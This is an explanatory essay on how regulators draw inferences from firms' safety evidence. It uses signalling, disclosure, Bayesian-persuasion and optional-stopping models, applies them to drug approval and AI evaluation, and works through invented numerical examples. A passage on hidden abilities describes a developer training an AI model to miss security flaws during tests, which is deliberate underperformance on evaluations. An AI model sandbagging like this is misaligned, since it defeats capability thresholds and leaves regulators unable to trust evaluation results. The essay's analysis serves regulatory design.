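# How Regulators Learn from Firms' Safety Claims: Strategic Disclosure and Approval Thresholds

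## What the regulator and the firm know, and how approval depends on belief

Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product until a public authority has reviewed evidence about it and given permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on new drugs this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides on new types of aircraft. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation by the regulator's power both to make the firm run tests and to use the results to stop the firm from going further. The firm, however, wants permission, usually knows more about the product than the regulator does, and has some freedom over what it tests and discloses. Economists study this problem as a signalling game, a model in which one player has information and another, who has the power to act, tries to infer that information from what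 the first player does.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts the disaster after which American drug law added an approval step. In 1937 the control laboratory of the S.E. Massengill Company cleared a new liquid form of sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company shipped 633 crates. A month later, after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, a laboratory of the American Medical Association ran the first toxicity test and found diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. By the time inspectors retrieved the remaining stock, more than 100 people had died. From 1938, firms had to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

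The same question arises with artificial intelligence, because judgments about how dangerous a new model is rest largely on tests that its developer ran. Developers know how their models did on internal evaluations but leave much of this information undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders test models too, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between them and the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces, without a view of the company's internal systems.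 Six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

### The order of play

The game begins when the firm learns its type, which is what it privately knows about its product, mainly how safe it is. In the simplest version, there are only two types, safe and unsafe. The firm then chooses which tests to run and sends the regulator a report. A report can be a test result, a safety argument, a claim without evidence, or anything else the firm tells or shows the regulator, and silence also counts as one. The regulator reads the report, revises its belief about how likely the product is to be safe, and approves or refuses it.

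*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general form of such games. The regulator starts with a prior belief, the probability it assigns to "safe" before seeing the report, and both sides know this prior. After seeing the report, it holds a posterior belief. The regulator never observes the type itself, so it learns only from the report.

Real firms rarely know their type this exactly. Massengill, for example, had run no toxicity test. Carpenter and Ezell start from a model of drug approval in which the firm merely begins with a more precise prior than the regulator, and both then observe the same experiments. That fits drugs fairly well, since a firm has to register a drug before testing it on people, though they concede that a drug's sponsor may see parts of the late-stage trial records that the regulator does not. They describe worse cases for AI, where a regulator might know the developer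 but see only some of its tests, evaluate the original model but never see a modified version, or not learn that the model exists at all.

### The approval threshold

Suppose that refusing a product leaves the regulator with a payoff of zero. Approving a safe product gains B, and approving an unsafe one loses L. If the regulator believes with probability p that the product is safe, approval is worth on average

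p × B − (1 − p) × L.

The regulator should approve when this is at least zero. Rearranging gives the approval threshold:

approve when p ≥ L / (B + L).

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, use the same condition in their model of drug approval. They call it the myopic cutoff because it applies to a regulator who has to decide without waiting for more evidence. The firm's payoff is simpler in their model because the firm gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad.

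As an invented example, suppose a safe approval brings a benefit of B = 1 and an unsafe one does harm of L = 9, so the threshold is 0.9. If the prior is 0.6, approving on the prior alone would be worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so the regulator refuses unless the report raises its belief to at least 0.9. Even then, a regulator who approves at a belief of exactly 0.9 expects one such product in ten to be unsafe. It accepts this because the benefit from the nine safe products just offsets the harm from the unsafe one.

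A similar rule applies to doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the formula that Pauker and Kassirer derived for this case: treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy person. Replacing H with L gives L / (B + L) again. B is the difference in outcome between treating and not treating a sick patient, so for a regulator it already includes what patients lose when a safe drug is rejected. With L at 9, raising B from 1 to 3 because patients have no other remedy lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75. If the regulator instead counts harm double, so that L is 18 and B is still 1, the threshold rises to about 0.95. Two regulators with the same evidence and the same belief can therefore disagree about approval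 solely because they value benefit and harm differently.

### How a report moves belief

Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds. The prior odds that the product is safe are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The regulator multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier a safe firm is than an unsafe one to send this particular report:

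posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A belief of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, which is six times the starting odds of 1.5. So in this example the regulator approves after a report only if a safe firm is at least six times as likely to send it as an unsafe firm is.

Massengill's laboratory report is at the bottom of the scale, because a poisonous syrup can taste, look and smell as good as a harmless one. If both types of firm would send the report with equal probability, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1.5, the belief stays at 0.6 and the regulator refuses approval, regardless of how long the report is or how much work went into it.

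At the other extreme, only a safe firm can send the report. If diethylene glycol were the only possible danger, a sound chemical analysis that found none would be such a report. An unsafe firm sends it with probability zero, so the ratio is infinite and the regulator's belief that the firm is safe rises to 1.

Most tests fall somewhere between. Suppose safe products pass a test 90 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 15 per cent. The ratio for a pass is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, which raises the regulator's belief that the product is safe to exactly 0.9, just enough for approval. If unsafe products pass 30 per cent of the time, the ratio is 3, the belief reaches only about 0.82, and the regulator refuses the product even though it passed. The two tests differ only in how often unsafe products pass, so a firm that reports a pass without that rate leaves out a figure the regulator needs to calculate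 the ratio.

The ratio also depends on how firms behave. In Sobel's definition of equilibrium, the regulator's belief after a report must be consistent with which types of firm actually send it, and each type sends whatever report serves it best given how the regulator will respond. If unsafe firms learn to imitate a report that once came only from safe ones, the ratio for that report falls towards 1 even though its wording hasn't changed.

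### Pooling, separating and what a firm can prove

Firms pool when different types act alike, so the regulator learns nothing about which is which, as when every applicant, safe or unsafe, submits the same clean taste test. They separate when their actions let the regulator tell the types apart, as when only the makers of safe cars offer a long warranty because only they can afford to honour it. Sobel notes that many equilibria lie in between, with some types sending the same report and others sending different ones.

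The harm from pooling depends on the regulator's prior. At a prior of 0.6, the regulator rejects every product, so all the harm comes from false rejections. It gains nothing, whereas with full separation it would approve the safe 60 per cent and gain 0.6 per product on average. At a prior of 0.95, it would approve every product, and the harm would come from false approvals. Its average payoff would then be 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, compared with 0.95 under separation.

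Cheap talk is a claim that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check, such as a line in an application stating that the firm puts safety first. Suppose that every safe firm writes the line and that, at first, only one unsafe firm in ten does. The ratio is 10, so the regulator's belief that the firm is safe rises to about 0.94, and it approves. The other unsafe firms then have every reason to write the line too. Once more than one in six unsafe firms does, the ratio falls below 6 and the regulator no longer approves firms on the basis of the line. Sobel states the general result that if all types rank the regulator's possible decisions in the same order, cheap talk cannot lead it to treat them differently. The result applies here because safe and unsafe firms all want approval.

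Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, under fairly general assumptions, cheap talk can carry more information when the sender and receiver have more similar preferences. Liability can bring a firm's preferences closer to the regulator's. If approval earns a firm 1 but an unsafe product would cost it 2 in damages (again an illustration), a firm with an unsafe product would rather not be approved, so the regulator can believe a firm that simply says its product is ready.

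A firm can withhold verifiable evidence but cannot fake it. An example is a crash-test result that the regulator can confirm with the laboratory. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* observes that most theory of direct communication assumes either verifiable evidence or cheap talk. Sobel gives the example of a pianist with a piano at hand, who can prove that she plays at least this well but perhaps not that she plays no better, since she might be holding back. Because firms can withhold evidence, the regulator has to decide what to infer when a firm shows nothing. The usual answer is unravelling, in which firms with good news disclose it until the regulator infers that any firm still silent is bad.

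Commitment means fixing a rule in advance and keeping to it, even when breaking it would later be advantageous. Henry and Ottaviani see the modern FDA as able to commit because, since the reforms of 1962, it has been able to set the standard for a drug, such as the margin of error, before the research starts. In the running example, approval at a belief of exactly 0.9 is worth zero on average, so a regulator that does not pay for the research is tempted to demand more, since it loses nothing by doing so. Firms foresee this demand and abandon doubtful products sooner. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator does better by promising a standard somewhat lower than the one it would otherwise hold out for, though still above 0.9, and the firm also gains.

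### Two senses in which a threshold leaks

A threshold reveals a firm's type only when it makes safe and unsafe firms behave differently. Suppose a regulator commits to approving every product that reaches a certain score on a test. Approval is worth 1 to either type of firm. Any firm can reach any score by spending enough on preparation, but preparation costs an unsafe firm more and does not make products safer. The costs in the table are again illustrative, and the prior is still 0.6.

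| Mark | Cost to a safe firm | Cost to an unsafe firm | Who reaches it | Belief about a firm that does | Regulator's average payoff per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.3 | Both types | 0.6 | −3 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 1.5 | Safe firms only | 1 | 0.6 |
| High | 1.2 | 4.0 | Nobody | No such firm | 0 |

A stricter standard is not always more informative. At the low mark, both safe and unsafe firms pass, so the types pool. They pool again at the high mark, where neither type tries because preparation costs even a safe firm more than approval is worth. Only the middle mark separates them, because a safe firm will pay to reach it and an unsafe firm will not. This is a simple case of the condition Sobel gives for separating equilibria in general, that a strong signal must cost the better type less.

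People also say a threshold leaks when firms find out what it is, whether from a published guideline, a talkative official or past decisions. In this kind of leak, information passes from the regulator to the firms rather than from the firms to the regulator, and one kind can occur without the other. All three marks in the table are public, yet two of them leave the regulator at its prior. Keeping a mark secret doesn't by itself make firms easier to tell apart either. If the regulator applied the middle mark without announcing it, a safe firm might prepare only for the low one and lose an approval it should have had.

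## What silence and vague claims tell a regulator

A firm with verifiable evidence can withhold it or describe it in terms that are true but too vague to settle the regulator's decision. Two papers from 1981 showed that, under certain assumptions, neither tactic helps the firm. Much of the later theory covers cases where one of these assumptions fails, and several of the assumptions fit approval regulation poorly.

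### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says the box holds at least six, a buyer should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

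Let a firm's type be its product's safety score, from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Suppose for the moment that the firm benefits from any rise in the regulator's estimate of that score. If all firms stayed silent, the regulator would estimate 50 for each of them, so every firm above 50 would show its score. The firms still silent would average 25, so those above 25 would show theirs too, and then those above 12.5. The process ends only when the regulator infers that any silent firm has a score of zero.

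Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, shows without a round-by-round argument that every report reveals the firm's true score, however the firm words it. The regulator's estimate can't end up below a firm's true score, because the firm could always have shown the score. A regulator that follows Bayes' rule also makes estimates that are right on average across all firms, so if it underestimates none of them, it can't overestimate any either. Milgrom's example is a salesman and a buyer, but he lists regulated firms and their regulators among the cases the model fits.

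The argument holds only if evidence is verifiable, so that a claim can be vague but not false, and disclosure is free. The regulator must also know that the firm holds evidence. Milgrom concedes that his buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few regulators can do. Finally, the regulator must be sceptical enough to assume the worst score the claim allows. Grossman points out that this requires only an understanding of the seller's motives, not past experience with the seller. However, Bertomeu (2022), in *Disclosure Paternalism*, cites extensive evidence, including laboratory experiments, that people do not immediately assume the worst from silence.

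### Vague claims and a yes-or-no decision

Unravelling also depends on the firm gaining from every improvement in the estimate. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can choose any quantity and buys a little more whenever the product looks a little better. When a regulator can only approve or refuse, a firm gains nothing from looking better than approval requires.

With the same scores, suppose the regulator approves a firm when its expected score is at least 60. The numbers in this section are illustrative. A firm can prove a claim such as "at least 20" without revealing its exact score, perhaps by passing a test of that difficulty. Suppose every firm that can truthfully make this claim does so and adds nothing. Their scores run evenly from 20 to 100 and average 60. The regulator therefore approves all of them, which is 80 per cent of firms, even though half of them score below 60.

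Suppose instead that the regulator assumes the worst score consistent with the claim. It treats "at least 20" as 20 and refuses approval. Firms that score 60 or more respond by proving "at least 60", which the others cannot do, and the regulator approves only these firms, which make up 40 per cent of the total.

Both outcomes are equilibria, because in each one the regulator interprets the claim correctly given which firms make it. Under the lenient reading, a firm with a score of 95 is already approved and gains nothing by being more precise. The vague claim therefore comes from both strong and weak firms, and 60 is the right estimate. Under the sceptical reading, strong firms make precise claims, so only a firm that cannot prove 60 would say "at least 20", and the regulator is right to refuse it. There are also equilibria in between, with the cut-off anywhere from 20 to 60.

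The regulator does better under the sceptical reading. Suppose its payoff from each approval is the firm's score minus 60. Under the lenient reading, its gains on strong firms exactly cancel its losses on weak ones. Under the sceptical reading, approved firms average 80, so it gains an average of 20 points per approval, or 8 per applicant.

Milgrom's averaging argument fails here because a firm with 95 no longer minds an estimate of 60, and underestimates of strong firms allow overestimates of weak ones. The regulator can prevent this by announcing that it will credit firms only with what they have proved. Strong firms lose nothing by complying, and once they do, the regulator is not tempted to break its word, so this commitment is easier to keep than the lowered standard in Henry and Ottaviani's model.

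### Firms that have nothing to show

Managers often hold information, such as an earnings forecast, that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why they are reluctant to release it. According to the summary in Gao (2023), *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, the reason is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with unfavourable information can stay silent and pass for one with none. Only managers whose information is more favourable than some cut-off disclose it.

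Suppose 30 per cent of firms have no evidence. Nobody has measured their products, but the scores would be spread like everyone else's and average 50. The other 70 per cent know their scores and can either show them or say nothing. If those at or above the approval threshold T show their scores and those below it keep quiet, the average score behind silence is

(0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × T/100 × T/2) / (0.3 + 0.7 × T/100).

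In the numerator, 0.3 × 50 comes from firms without evidence and the rest from firms hiding bad evidence. The regulator approves silent firms if this average is at least T. The average equals T at about 35. A formula in *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) gives the same value for Dye's model with evenly spread values.

| Approval threshold | Average score of silent firms | Decision on silent firms | False approvals, share of all firms | False rejections, share of all firms |
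|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.3 | Approve | 20% | 0% |
| 30 | 35.6 | Approve | 30% | 0% |
| 40 | 35.5 | Refuse | 0% | 18% |
| 60 | 38.3 | Refuse | 0% | 12% |

With a threshold of 30, the regulator approves firms that stay silent, even one that knows its score is 5. If the regulator raises the threshold to 40, it no longer approves silent firms, so a firm with good evidence has to disclose it. But the regulator then also refuses good products that nobody has measured.

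The table assumes that a firm with good evidence shows it even when the regulator would approve the firm anyway. Gao uses "truth-leaning" equilibria, in which a firm gets a vanishingly small reward for showing all its evidence. Without this reward, firms with good evidence may also stay silent. Silent firms then average 50, and the regulator can approve them at any threshold up to 50. The assumption makes no difference at thresholds below 35. Bertomeu notes that in models of this type, the average for silent firms is lowest when it equals the cut-off, so no pattern of withholding can push it below 35.

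A bad firm can hide more when more of the other firms really have no evidence. If 10 per cent of firms lacked evidence, silence would be enough for approval only at thresholds below about 24. If 60 per cent did, it would be enough at thresholds up to about 44.

### Secrets and other costs of disclosure

Grossman warned that his result does not hold when disclosure is costly. Verrecchia modeled that case in 1983, and *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) later extended his model. The manager of a risky asset knows its value and can disclose it to traders at a cost, so the manager discloses only if that raises their estimate by more than the cost. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, managers with assets worth less than 20 stay silent. Those assets are worth 10 on average, and a manager whose asset is worth exactly 20 is indifferent,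 because disclosing leaves 20 − 10 = 10. Silence therefore lowers traders' estimate from 50 to 10, but not to the worst case of 0.

The main drawback of disclosing evidence about a regulated product is usually what others can learn from it. A full test report may show competitors how the product works. It may also contain findings that are dangerous to spread, such as a way to bypass a safeguard. For some firms, these drawbacks could outweigh the value of approval.

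Suppose every firm knows its score, but half of them, whatever their scores, have secrets worth more to them than approval. That half stays silent, and so do other firms whose scores are too low. At a threshold of 60, the silent firms average 42.5, so the regulator refuses them all, including the 20 per cent of all firms that have secrets and score above 60. At a threshold of 40, the silent firms average about 41, so the regulator approves them all. Firms with bad results and no secrets then get through, because the regulator cannot tell them from firms with a legitimate reason for silence. Confidential submission makes silence harder to excuse, since a firm that can show its findings to the regulator without publishing them has less reason to withhold them.

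### Abilities that a firm can hide

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study a general setting in which the messages a person can send depend on their true type. For example, Sobel's pianist can play badly on purpose, but a beginner cannot choose to play well. Many technical abilities work the same way. If an AI model can find security flaws, its developer can train it to miss them during a test, but a developer cannot make a model find flaws that are beyond its ability.

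This asymmetry helps a regulator that rewards ability, such as an authority licensing pilots, because able candidates choose to show what they can do. It works against a regulator that restricts ability. Rules for AI often restrict it through a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework or a law requires stronger safeguards. Suppose models' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the safeguards apply from 80 upwards. A developer whose model is at 90 can submit a performance of 50, and so can an honest developer whose model is at 50. A sceptical regulator can't tell them apart, because either model could have an ability as high as 100 and neither developer can prove that its model is unable to do more than it showed. If the regulator assumes the worst, it imposes safeguards on every developer, although four-fifths of them have models below the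 threshold. If it takes performance at face value, it imposes safeguards only on developers who choose to reveal an ability of 80 or more.

A more elaborate reporting system would not solve this problem. Economists usually use the revelation principle here, which holds that whatever a regulator can achieve with any system of reports, it can also achieve by asking each firm for its type and giving it no reason to lie. Green and Laffont give a condition for the principle to hold under partial verification. Roughly, if a firm at 90 can pass for 60, and a firm at 60 can pass for 30, then the firm at 90 must also be able to pass for 30. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that this condition may be too restrictive in general, but it holds for an ability that firms can hide to any degree. The regulator therefore need only consider systems in which firms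 report truthfully. In any such system, the firm at 90 must do at least as well as the firm at 30, because it can send every report that the firm at 30 can. To restrict only the most capable products, the regulator needs something else, such as a penalty for hidden abilities discovered later or a way of measuring ability that the firm does not control.

### Compulsory disclosure and wilful ignorance

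Where disclosure is free, Grossman saw no need for a law making firms disclose what they know, since sellers would disclose anyway. He thought such a law could even do harm, because buyers could sue over anything a seller left out. Sellers would then disclose enormous amounts, much of it irrelevant, and buyers would struggle to find what matters. But he allowed that a duty to disclose seems useful when a buyer doesn't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. A regulator facing a new technology is often in that position.

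The duty also addresses some of the failures described above. If firms must report exact scores, they can no longer just claim "at least 20". If the regulator enforces the duty perfectly, firms with bad evidence can no longer pretend to have none. The duty also protects a regulator, or a public, that is not sceptical enough. In Bertomeu's example, many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until the law required it, even though posting cost almost nothing, and health outcomes improved afterwards.

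Enforcement is rarely perfect, however. Franke and Simons add to Dye's model a duty to disclose that applies only to firms below a certain value. The further a firm is below that threshold, the more likely the authorities are to catch it if it stays silent. A firm they catch must reveal its value and pay a penalty. If the penalty equals what the firm would gain by staying silent, the firm complies only when the chance of detection is at least one half. For example, if the threshold is a score of 30 and the chance of detection falls steadily from 80 per cent at a score of zero to nothing at 30, firms with evidence comply if they score below about 11 and illegally stay silent if they score between 11 and 30.

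Stronger enforcement makes more of the worst firms disclose, but it also raises the average quality of the firms that stay silent. In the earlier case, where 30 per cent of firms have no evidence, if the regulator perfectly enforces disclosure of every score below 20, it can approve silent firms at thresholds up to about 44, instead of 35. In Franke and Simons's model, fewer strong firms disclose voluntarily because silent firms have a better reputation. Total disclosure falls, although prices become more accurate on average.

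Bertomeu worries about people who rely on the duty to disclose. The investors in his model do not think about firms' motives. They value a silent firm at whatever silent firms turned out to be worth last time. With the same 30 per cent of firms lacking evidence and no duty to disclose, investors who first value silent firms at 50 lower that to 36.5 after one round and to about 35.4 after the next, which is the value fully rational investors would give. If the duty works perfectly, only firms without evidence are silent, so the valuation stays at 50. When firms then find a way round the rule, investors overpay for silent firms by 13.5 points. A regulator that has come to trust its own reporting rules could make the same mistake.

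Bertomeu notes that a regulator can't force an uninformed firm to disclose evidence it doesn't have. Massengill had no toxicity results for its elixir, so a rule requiring firms to disclose such results would not have produced any.

The duty to disclose can give firms a reason not to test. Suppose the threshold is 45 and the regulator enforces disclosure perfectly. A firm that reports nothing must have no evidence, so its expected score is 50 and the regulator approves it. If it tested, it would face a 45 per cent chance of having to report a score below 45 and being refused, so it is better off not testing. If no firm tests, the regulator approves every product, including the 45 per cent that fall below the threshold. Without the duty, if 30 per cent of firms lacked evidence, silent firms would score about 36 on average. The regulator would refuse them, so a firm would have to test to have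 any chance of approval.

Whitmeyer and Zhang find a related effect when gathering evidence is costly and the firm wants the evaluator's estimate to be as high as possible. If the evaluator can see what the firm investigates, there is an equilibrium in which the firm investigates nothing, because evidence cannot raise the estimate on average and the evaluator does not hold a known lack of evidence against the firm. If the investigation is hidden, the evaluator becomes suspicious of silence, which gives the firm a reason to investigate when the cost is low enough. The evaluator is therefore never worse off when it cannot watch the firm gather evidence.

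A firm benefits from not testing only if the regulator would approve an untested product. At a threshold of 60 the regulator would not, and a firm has a 40 per cent chance of scoring high enough, so it tests whenever testing costs less than 40 per cent of the value of approval. At a threshold of 45, the regulator could also get firms to test by refusing every untested product. It would have to commit to this rule, because approving an untested product gains it 5 points on average. If testing costs little enough for firms to comply, the regulator would approve 55 per cent of products, with an average score of 72.5, and gain about 15 points per applicant instead of 5.

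A firm that must run a test still has much control over the evidence. Gao observes that verifying that data are real is easier than verifying that they are complete, and that even under mandatory disclosure the firm largely decides which observations to include.

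## When the firm designs, stops and selects its own tests

A firm can bias the evidence in its favour without faking results. It can choose a test that unsafe products pass fairly often, stop testing when the results look good, or run a test many times and report only the best run. Each choice affects how often an unsafe product gets a favourable report, and so how much such a report should change the regulator's belief.

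### The test that suits the firm best

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the design of tests with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. Both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. Under the investigation that produces the most convictions, she convicts 60 per cent, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed it.

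A firm that wants approval can do the same. Suppose it knows no more than the regulator about whether its product is safe, tests are free, and the regulator sees both the test's design and its result. As before, the prior probability that the product is safe is 0.6, and the regulator approves only if that probability rises to at least 0.9. It gains 1 from approving a safe product and loses 9 from approving an unsafe one. The firm's best test passes every safe product and one in six unsafe ones. Out of 300 products, all 180 safe ones pass and so do 20 of the 120 unsafe ones. After a pass, the probability that the product is safe is 180/200, or 0.9, so the regulator approves two thirds of all products. The regulator's gain of 180 on the safe products is offset by its loss of 20 × 9 on the unsafe ones.

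No other test gets the firm more approvals. By Bayes' rule, the regulator's belief after the test must average 0.6, the prior. The regulator approves a product only if its belief is at least 0.9, and its belief about refused products can't fall below zero. If it approves a share *a* of products, 0.9 × *a* can't exceed 0.6, so *a* is at most two thirds.

If some safe products failed, the firm could redesign the test to let them pass, which would bring more approvals and make a pass more convincing. If the regulator's belief that a product is safe were above 0.9 after a pass, the firm could let a few more unsafe products through and still get approval. Under the firm's best test, the regulator is therefore certain that a product is unsafe after a fail, and indifferent between approving and refusing after a pass.

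The regulator can do better by committing to a higher threshold before the firm designs the test.

| Test | Unsafe products that pass | Belief after a pass | Products approved | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's best test, threshold 0.9 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 66.7% | 0 |
| Firm's best test, threshold 0.95 | 7.9% | 0.95 | 63.2% | 0.32 |
| Fully informative test | 0% | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

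If the regulator insists on certainty, the firm chooses the fully informative test, because approval for 60 per cent of products is better than approval for none. This works only if the regulator really would refuse to approve on weaker evidence. If a test left it with a 0.92 probability that a product was safe, it would gain by approving the product, and a firm that expected this would never offer the fully informative test.

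Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the firm cannot conceal or distort the result. They show that concealment would make no difference if the regulator knew which test the firm had run and the firm could not fake results. The regulator could then treat silence as a failure, as in the unravelling argument. They cite drug trials as a close match to their assumption, since a company must submit the design to the FDA in advance and a departure from it invalidates the study. They also show that a firm can't gain more under any other rules of communication. Two thirds is therefore the highest approval rate a firm in this example can get from a regulator that reasons correctly.

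Firms usually know something about their product before they choose a test, so their choice can reveal information. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) studies this case when tests cost money and good and bad news can cost different amounts to produce. In a drug trial, bad news may cost more because the company has to use existing drugs to treat patients who don't recover. As long as good news is not too expensive relative to bad news, firms with different information choose different tests. Confident firms choose more informative tests than they otherwise would, to stop less confident firms from copying them, and the regulator learns more than it would if it already knew what the firm knew.

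The result can change when good news costs the firm much more than bad news, as when a start-up pays its engineers a bonus for every feature that works. A thorough test then costs the most for firms that expect to do well. Firms of different types may choose the same test, and the regulator can learn less than it would if the firm had no private information.

### Stopping when the evidence looks good

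Tests usually take time, and the firm can watch the results come in. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the firm and the regulator both see evidence as it continuously arrives, and their shared belief that the product is safe rises with good results and falls with bad ones. The firm pays for the research and gives up when this belief falls so low that approval is no longer worth pursuing. It gives up sooner when the approval threshold is higher.

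They compare three arrangements, each of which they match to a period of American drug regulation:

- **Firm authority.** The firm asks for approval once, and the regulator must accept or refuse for good. After 1905, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not ask for more research.
- **No commitment.** The regulator can hold out for more evidence whenever it likes, as the FDA could after 1938.
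- **Regulator commitment.** The regulator fixes the threshold before the research starts, as the FDA has been able to do since 1962.

Under firm authority, the firm applies as soon as the belief reaches 0.9, because more evidence could only hurt its chances. If research is almost free and nobody minds waiting, the firm gives up only when the product is almost certainly unsafe. The belief then ends at either 0.9 or nearly zero, as it does with Kamenica and Gentzkow's best test. So a firm can get two thirds of its products approved by choosing when to stop an ordinary test, without needing a cleverly designed one.

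The next table shows the solution of Henry and Ottaviani's model for the running example, with some invented numbers added: approval is worth 1 to the firm, research costs 0.24 a year, and both sides discount future payoffs at 0.24 a year. The evidence drifts up for safe products and down for unsafe ones, by 0.71 standard deviations a year. The chance of approval is (*p* − *s*)/(*S* − *s*), where *p* is the starting belief that the product is safe, *s* is the belief at which the firm gives up, and *S* is the belief at which the regulator approves. Under firm authority this is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or one half.

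| Arrangement | Approval threshold | Belief at which the firm gives up | False approvals, share of all products | False rejections, share of all products | Regulator's payoff | Regulator's and firm's payoffs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm authority | 0.90 | 0.30 | 5% | 15% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Regulator commitment | 0.96 | 0.42 | 1.4% | 28% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| No commitment | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.2% | 51% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

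When the regulator cannot commit to an approval threshold in advance, it almost never approves an unsafe product. But most safe products also go unapproved, because the firm expects a high threshold and gives up after only slightly bad news.

A regulator that can commit to an approval threshold chooses one below 0.98. Since 0.98 is its best threshold given when the firm gives up, lowering it slightly does the regulator almost no harm. The lower threshold also keeps the firm testing for longer after bad news, which benefits the regulator much more because the firm always gives up earlier than the regulator would like. The regulator lowers the threshold until the harm from a further reduction would equal the benefit from longer testing, which happens here at about 0.96.

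Henry and Ottaviani find one exception, when the regulator also counts the cost of research. It may then commit to a stricter threshold than it otherwise would, to discourage firms from testing unpromising drugs.

Whether firm authority or regulator commitment is better depends on the cost of research. When research is free and nobody minds waiting, regulator commitment is clearly better, because it leads to full information and no errors. In the table, the combined payoff is slightly higher under firm authority. If research cost half as much, the payoff would be higher under regulator commitment, at 0.33 compared with 0.31. Costly research favours firm authority partly because every safe product the firm abandons is a loss, and a higher threshold leads it to abandon more of them. The regulator also ignores the firm's profit from approval, so it waits longer to approve than someone who counted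 both sides' payoffs would.

The reversal therefore depends on weighting the firm's profit and the public's benefit equally. A regulator that cares only about the public gains nothing on average under firm authority, whatever research costs, because it approves when its belief is exactly 0.9.

### Thresholds that fall after bad results

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator commits to a threshold that stays the same throughout the research. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) shows that a regulator can do better by letting the threshold depend on past results. The regulator starts with a fixed threshold. When the evidence becomes so poor that the firm is about to give up, the regulator lowers the threshold just enough to keep it testing. If the evidence then improves, the threshold stays at the lower level. It falls again only when the evidence reaches a new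 low, and eventually the regulator lets the firm quit.

The regulator gets nothing from a firm that quits. If it lowers the approval threshold to a level still above 0.9, any later approval gives the regulator a positive expected payoff.

Regulators can put such a rule into practice by allowing a second trial after a failed one. Suppose a successful trial multiplies the odds that the product is safe by 30, and a failed one divides them by 3. The prior odds are 1.5, so success in the first trial raises them to 45, a belief of 0.98, while failure lowers them to 0.5. If the regulator then allows a second trial with the same standard and it succeeds, the odds rise to 15, a belief of 0.94. Allowing the second trial therefore lowers the threshold for the evidence as a whole, even though the standard for each trial stays the same.

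Approvals that take longer therefore include more mistakes. In this example, about 2 per cent of products approved after one trial are unsafe, compared with 6 per cent of those approved after two. McClellan sees similar reasoning in the FDA's 2018 proposal to drop one of its criteria for success in trials of Alzheimer's drugs, which had failed repeatedly. He acknowledges that this case involved many drugs, while his model has only one.

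McClellan also considers a firm that starts out knowing more than the regulator. The regulator may offer a fast track, with a low initial threshold that jumps up if the results are poor. This appeals less to a firm with serious doubts about its product than to a confident one, because the doubtful firm expects to lose its place on the fast track. The regulator can therefore tell the two apart by their choice of track. The regulator has to commit to this arrangement, whereas the falling threshold can also arise without commitment when the firm has no private information.

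### Showing the best of several tries

A regulator that knew about the successful second trial but not the failed first one would put its belief at 0.98 instead of 0.94. The error can be much larger when a firm has run many tests and shows only the best.

Suppose a safe product passes a test 90 per cent of the time, an unsafe one passes 5 per cent of the time, and each try is independent. The chance that an unsafe product passes at least once in *n* tries is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The last column gives the correct belief for a regulator that knows the number of tries but learns only that at least one passed.

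| Number of tries | Unsafe products with at least one pass | Safe products with at least one pass | Correct belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 14% | 99.9% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 23% | Nearly 100% | 0.87 |
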